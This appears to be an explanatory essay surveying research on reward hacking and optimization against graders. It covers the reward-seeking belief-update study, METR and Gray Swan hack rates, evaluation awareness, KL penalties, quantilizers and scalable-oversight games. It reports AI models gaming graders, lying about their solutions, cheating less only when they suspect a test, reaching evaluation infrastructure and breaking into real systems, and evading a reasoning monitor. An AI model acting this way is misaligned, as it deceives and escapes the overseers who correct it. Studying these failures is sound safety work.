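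One of the institute's evaluations was misconfigured and had no legitimate solution. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually attempted to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure from the open internet, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. The incident is evidence about unforeseen actions, which tests with planted loopholes leave out. The US standards agency NIST says that running code gives an agent many new, unintended ways to complete a task. But a single incident can't establish that such attempts become more common as models become more capable.

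### Whether training makes models aim at the grader

A count of hacks doesn't explain why a model cheats. The model may have learned a few bad habits that happened to earn reward, or it may be *reward-seeking*, which means acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards even where users or developers want something else. Reward-seeking would make a multi-proxy defense much harder to maintain, because the model can direct its effort towards answers that every judge accepts, including wrong ones.

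A reward-seeking model is difficult to recognize because it behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the research organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed the grader rewards. A model that aims to satisfy the grader should change its behavior in response.

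To instill the beliefs, the researchers had a language model write thousands of documents set in a fictional world, including news articles, internal memos, training manuals and academic papers. Some described what an automated grader at OpenAI rewards, and others described what another authority prefers, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. In one version of this world, the grader might reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second version reversed the preferences. Each side of each conflict had about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each version and gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

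Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been easier, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples, including one in which GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

The documents also had to describe two authorities in conflict. In early trials with only one, a model that had learned that the grader liked list comprehensions might infer that users liked them too, and write them to please the users. Once users and grader want opposite things, pleasing one means disappointing the other. Let $p_1$ be how often the model uses a coding feature after learning that the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and let $p_2$ be how often it uses the feature after learning the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between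 the logarithms of the odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model follows the grader's preference. Using odds keeps the measure from saturating when a model already uses a feature almost always or almost never.

The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

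They then applied it to checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning run that produced OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose from early to late checkpoints. When the documents instead described a conflict between two other authorities, the average preference stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, although the strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

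Preferences about code style are harmless, so the researchers ran a similar experiment with honesty. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who preferred honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders preferred.

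| Checkpoint of the o3 run | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint was also more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested only under that belief would have seen an improvement.

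However, the late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it was given any of the documents. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, and the researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. This doesn't explain why the two sets affected the late checkpoint so differently, but it makes the individual percentages less informative than the gap between them.

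Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to the grader. The beliefs shifted the unmodified gpt-oss-120b's behavior towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 in versions that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. All the versions have the same number of parameters, so the comparison helps show the effect of training. In the o3 run, capability and exposure to graders increased together, so either could have caused the upward trend.

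The researchers supplied the system's beliefs about its checks, so these experiments test whether it acts on those beliefs, but not whether it can learn more about the checks than the designers know. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the coding tasks they tested. The results still weaken one argument for relying on several checks, namely that training by a grader need not produce a policy that aims for the grader's approval. Such a policy isn't inevitable, but a model trained heavily for capability did move toward one.

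In the study's tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they didn't always put such reasoning into words. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and partial credit causally affect whether it games a task.

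In June 2026, cheating became frequent enough to spoil a major capability measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated before, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

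The stricter estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so capability alone can't explain its higher rate of cheating. METR hadn't planted the loopholes the model used in these tests, so this result comes closer to testing unforeseen actions than the experiments with games do. In ordinary use, serious misbehavior was much rarer. When OpenAI replayed its own employees' coding tasks, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400, still more often than its predecessor did.

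In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026) reports that the agents set up a message board and began a wide range of "cheating R&D", though METR had to rely heavily on often-unreliable AI agents to analyze the transcripts. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the agents were looking for ways to deceive the evaluation's automatic scorer.

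### Low rates in the newest models

Later results look better for the defenders. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with a test of reward hacking. Faisal describes a set of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, and gives these rates:

| Model | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
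| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models available have the lowest hacking rates. Claude Opus 5.5 hacked less than the older Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models hacked far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If capability by itself made models cheat, we would expect the opposite. Developers have evidently reduced this kind of cheating while making their models more capable, at least on tests like these.

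The exact figures should be treated with some caution. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table mean little. Gray Swan's launch statement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, which doesn't quite match the lowest score of 0.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

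A good score on this test also doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. The tracker separately measures whether attackers can redirect a model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Google's models did much better on that measure. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that attackers succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two Gemini 4 models.

The tracker measures how readily a model uses loopholes that the testers thought of and can recognize. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store hacked the task by deleting a large file that another team was still using. A model that found a loophole unknown to the testers could pass. The test also puts no training pressure on the model, and a small number of runs can miss rare behavior that training would reinforce. If a model cheats once in a thousand runs, a tester who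 runs it 125 times has a 12% chance of seeing it cheat. At that rate, a training run with 600,000 sampled answers, like the long science run of Yang and colleagues, would contain about 600 instances for the algorithm to reinforce.

Models may also cheat less because they recognize the test. peralice (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, examined this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* using a honeypot, an environment that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Some runs began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line hardly affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it, but Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%.

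The author did this work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and later replaced a title that described the model as paranoid. The result comes from one environment and one added sentence, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests. The sentence might instead have reminded the model to behave well, without making it more worried about being caught. Either way, Fable 5.2 distinguished between the two situations much more than its predecessor did. This is evidence about how well a model understands the checks, an ability that most of the other tests don't measure.

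Across a larger set of environments, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Fable 5.2's record seemed so good that peralice at first suspected the grader was raising false alarms. A closer reading showed that the model had claimed its solutions used numbers that differed materially from those in its code. It also cheated on a programming task that had a flawed grader but wasn't a honeypot. Peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved only on opportunities to cheat that look like tests.

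If that is right, hack rates will understate the problem most for the models that are best at recognizing tests. Let $a$ be a model's rate of cheating when it doesn't think anyone is testing its behavior, $b$ its rate when it does, and $q$ the share of test runs in which it notices. Testers will measure

$$q\,b + (1-q)\,a .$$

With $a = 34\%$ and $b = 7\%$, as in the honeypot, a model that notices nine tests out of ten would have a measured rate of 9.7%, while its rate outside tests could be 34%. A model that notices only one test in ten would have a measured rate of 31.3%. The first model would look more honest, with a measured rate less than a third of the second's, although the two behave identically when neither suspects a test.

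Anthropic publishes a figure related to $q$. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These numbers come from an analysis of the model's internal activity, so they don't depend on the model admitting its suspicion. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or even whether it made the behavior better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can correct a low hack rate for the model's awareness of the test.

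## Whether optimization can be limited or the checks strengthened in step

Even if any fixed set of checks fails under enough optimization, developers may never reach that point. They might limit how hard they optimize, or improve the checks as the policy improves.

### Penalizing distance from the starting model

The most common limit is the KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the starting model that Coste and Eisenstein and their colleagues used alongside their ensembles. Under a penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy score $U$:

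$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{U(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under this formula, an exploit that starts with probability $p$ becomes as common as ordinary answers once it outscores them by about $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a once-in-a-trillion exploit needs a lead of 2.8 points. Common habits need a much smaller lead. If a model starts out writing lists in 8% of its answers, raising that share to 50% adds 0.6 nats of divergence from the starting model, for a penalty of 0.06 points of reward. The penalty therefore does little against flaws that the starting model already exploits fairly often.

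A KL budget can let through even bizarre answers if the proxy is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential function decays, as with returns on financial markets. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting model, then for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget beats the target.

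To prove this, they take all the answers that score above some high level $t$ and make them more common, until they account for a share $c/t$ of the output. Each scores at least $t$, so together they add about $c$ points to the average. The cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)} .$$

Suppose $\Pr(U>t) = t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and $c = 10$. The policy can gain 10 points on average by giving answers that score above 10,000 once in a thousand times, which requires 0.02 nats of KL divergence. If it uses only answers that score above a million, it needs them once in 100,000 times, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With the light-tailed $\Pr(U>t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires about 10 nats at either level.

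In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gives the same answers as the starting model at least 999 times in a thousand, so it is hardly more useful than that model despite its high average score. The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training will find them. More reassuringly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit.

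The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written strings were roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though its scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model scores too highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. A stronger search might find worse errors.

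If reward models have light tails, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge makes mistakes only on middling answers, between −1 and 1, with a typical error of 2. Middling answers would then score 6 or more by mistake roughly a million times as often as answers would deserve such a score, so a hard search for high scores would return middling answers.

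A score with a maximum, like a rubric's, rules out the heavy-tailed trick, because an exploit used once in a thousand answers can add at most a thousandth of the maximum to the average score. But a cap can also be a mistake. If designers cap the profits and losses used to score a stock-trading agent, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss from growing once it passes the cap.

### Stopping before the true objective can fall

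For small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues worked out when training should stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Both the proxy and the true objective are then linear functions of these frequencies, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two directions.

Training begins by moving straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true objective if $\theta$ is less than 90°. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary, for example because it can't take an action more often than always, and has to turn. The proxy rises more slowly after each turn. Once the path is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction, the true objective could be falling if $\varphi + \theta > 90°$. The proxy's rate of increase is its maximum rate times $\cos\varphi$, so training should stop when

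$$\text{current rate} < \sin\theta \times \text{maximum rate}.$$

If $\theta$ is 30°, training stops when the proxy's rate of increase falls below 50% of its maximum, but if $\theta$ is 10°, training can continue until the rate falls to 17%.

This rule prevented every drop in the true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. The average loss was highest in a grid with a cliff along one edge, while half the runs in randomly generated environments lost about 0.1% or less. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as any objective within the angle could start to fall, even though nearly all the others would still be rising.

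The rule also needs an upper limit on the angle $\theta$. If the designers set that limit too low, the policy can do as badly as it would have without the rule. They can estimate $\theta$ from expert judgments of the true objective, but the estimate covers only the actions in their description and leaves out any they didn't think of.

Karwowski and colleagues also sketch a way to continue after stopping. The designers obtain a better measurement of the true objective, use it to correct the proxy, and resume training with a smaller $\theta$. If they can keep shrinking the error towards zero, the process ends at the best policy for the true objective.

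### Sampling from the best options

A *quantilizer*, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, doesn't pick the highest-scoring option at all. It starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ of actions, such as the actions people would take, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ by proxy score. This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

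$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c],$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution. The designers don't have to know what the cost is or which actions cause it. If people doing the job would cause a disaster once in a million times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 10,000 times.

A KL limit gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a cap on how much more likely any answer can become. In the heavy-tailed example, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats was enough to make once-in-a-trillion answers appear one time in a thousand, a billionfold increase. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ moves about 4.6 nats from the trusted distribution but never makes any answer more than 100 times as likely. Best-of-100 selection has the same cap, because an answer can be selected only if it is among the 100 the model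 wrote.

The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution being safe. If people would cause the disaster once in a hundred times, the bound at $q = 0.01$ is 100%. The guarantee also weakens over long tasks. A quantilizer that separately chooses each of ten steps with $q = 0.1$ can make a whole sequence ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The cap also applies to brilliant actions. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a billion times, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses it at most once in ten million times.

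Reducing $q$ allows more risk and may not produce better answers. Kwa and colleagues analyze choosing at random among answers that score above a threshold, which amounts to quantilizing. If the score's errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the chosen answers returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from errors.

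*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts cautious methods developed for small environments to language-model agents. It combines them with conformal techniques, which calibrate a system on past cases to keep its error rate below a chosen level. The usual conformal guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones, which becomes harder to ensure as an agent finds new strategies.

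### What limits cost a developer

A limit that only prevents the late decline, like stopping the science run of Yang and colleagues at its peak, sacrifices no performance and saves computing time. But developers can't see where the peak is, so they need a safety margin, which does sacrifice performance. The 10% to 44% that Karwowski and colleagues gave up is an estimate of that loss in toy environments.

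Competition makes the margin harder to keep. A developer that gives up a tenth of its model's performance may lose customers to one that takes the risk. Even a limit that improves the model can seem to make it worse if customers compare models by benchmark scores, which are also proxies. Coordination would reduce this disadvantage. In an assessment of four cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", partly because it thinks alignment and security have to mature faster than capabilities.

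### Adding criteria as the policy changes

Strengthening the checks is less demanding for developers than limiting optimization, because they can keep optimizing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a fixed rubric misses. For a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full marks as one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, so training doesn't favor the better answer.

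Their method looks for such differences during training. For each prompt, the current policy and a comparison model each write eight answers. The comparison model is either the starting model or a slightly earlier version of the policy. A language model compares the answers in pairs and turns any important difference that the rubric doesn't cover into a new weighted criterion. After removing duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the rubric. Policies trained this way did up to 8% better than those trained on the original rubrics alone.

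Rezaei and colleagues also calculate how far missing criteria can mislead training. Let $g_U$ be the update that a complete rubric would produce and $g_R$ the update from the current one. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1 ,$$

where $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. If these weigh 10 points and the new criteria supply 4 of them, the bound falls by 40%. The researchers don't claim that their method recovers every true criterion. It learns only from differences between answers, so if both models leave out the same warning, no comparison will reveal it.

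Another concern is that a judge that keeps learning alongside the policy might learn to cooperate with it. Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives* illustrates this with two agents that can each steal a cookie worth 1 point. If either stops the other's theft, the stopper gains 1 point and the thief loses 2. Each would gain by stopping a single theft, but if they meet every day, both do better by letting each other steal.

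The essay's author doubts that ordinary training would produce such a deal. Under simplifying assumptions, gradient descent makes a judge do about as well on the cases it received as the best fixed alternative would have. A judge that ignored a theft would score worse than one that stopped it, so training would correct it. This is a good reason not to expect collusion by default, although the author accepts that other training methods might behave differently. The argument doesn't apply to shared blind spots, because a judge can miss an exploit without colluding.

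### When the system outgrows its overseer

Researchers have also measured how well weaker models can check stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

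$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

where $E_G$ is the overseer's rating in the game and $E_H$ the opponent's. A player rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

They then compared skill in each game with general capability, as measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The last column gives the estimated success rate when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's:

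| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from greater capability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

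These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Whether a chain helps depends on how hard it is to cheat. Suppose an overseer and an opponent of equal general capability are evenly matched. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal capability, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and the two steps both succeed 58% of the time. Making the checker's job easier therefore matters more than adding steps.

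The researchers told the models to deceive, and the escapes were role-play, so the percentages aren't forecasts for trained systems. In the programming game, more capable opponents more often produced flaws that worked, but they didn't hide them better. Greater capability helps the overseer more in some tasks and the opponent more in others. When designers of a multi-proxy defense can choose how to check a behavior, they should prefer tasks where it helps the overseer more.

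### Repairing failures that have a benchmark

The best evidence that repairs can be fast is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. For each problem, five agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and read one another's results.

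The agents themselves optimized against several checks. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and on each one a method was graded by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score 43%, while an ordinary average would give it 63%. A method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

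The agents found a successful method for each of the ten problems. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap. The top method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. When the agents optimized against only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize. This is direct evidence for using several checks, at least when the optimizer is searching for training methods and the checks are fairly different.

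The limits on damage worked less well. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The evaluator accepted these losses because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Nothing suggests that the agents planned this, but a threshold that loose lets an optimizer sacrifice much of what the threshold is meant to protect.

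A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had retested the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioral audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is some evidence that a weaker system can help align a stronger one, but the two were close in capability, and Sonnet had optimized against the same kind of audit.

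Success on these ten problems is weaker evidence about problems nobody has identified, because the hidden benchmarks contained only new examples of known failures. An unknown failure may share a cause with a known one, and the same training could then reduce both. But Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure has no benchmark, and that fixing one failure can make another worse.

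This happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, when its models broke into real systems during evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such a test, but expects that other gaps remain.

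### Whether repairs come soon enough

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the checks improve as fast as the systems they score, and whether failures become visible before they do lasting harm.

The bound of Afrin and Shihab shows roughly how fast the checks must improve. If the next generation of systems searches a million candidates instead of a thousand, the designers have to halve the variance of the judges' combined error to keep the same guarantee. That seems achievable, for example with the stronger judges that reduced exploitation for Mahmoud and colleagues. But the bound doesn't cover a policy that learns which answers its judges overrate, and no similar formula shows how fast the checks must improve against such a policy.

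Automated research could speed up the repairs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that help develop their successors can speed up alignment research too. Chen and colleagues think alignment may still improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. An agent can try dozens of fixes in two days if each takes half an hour to test, but only one or two if the failure takes a day of work to appear.

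One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. A newer monitor that reads the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. Other safeguards would have caught that incident, including monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen. This supports the defenders' case for layering different kinds of safeguards, but Anthropic built some of them only after the incidents.

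Slow detection is tolerable when the damage is small and reversible, since the designers can learn from each failure what to fix. It is much more dangerous when a single failure could be permanent. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control lasts if every use of an oversight scheme carries the same risk of permanently losing control. At 1% per use, the chance of still being in control falls below one half after 69 uses.
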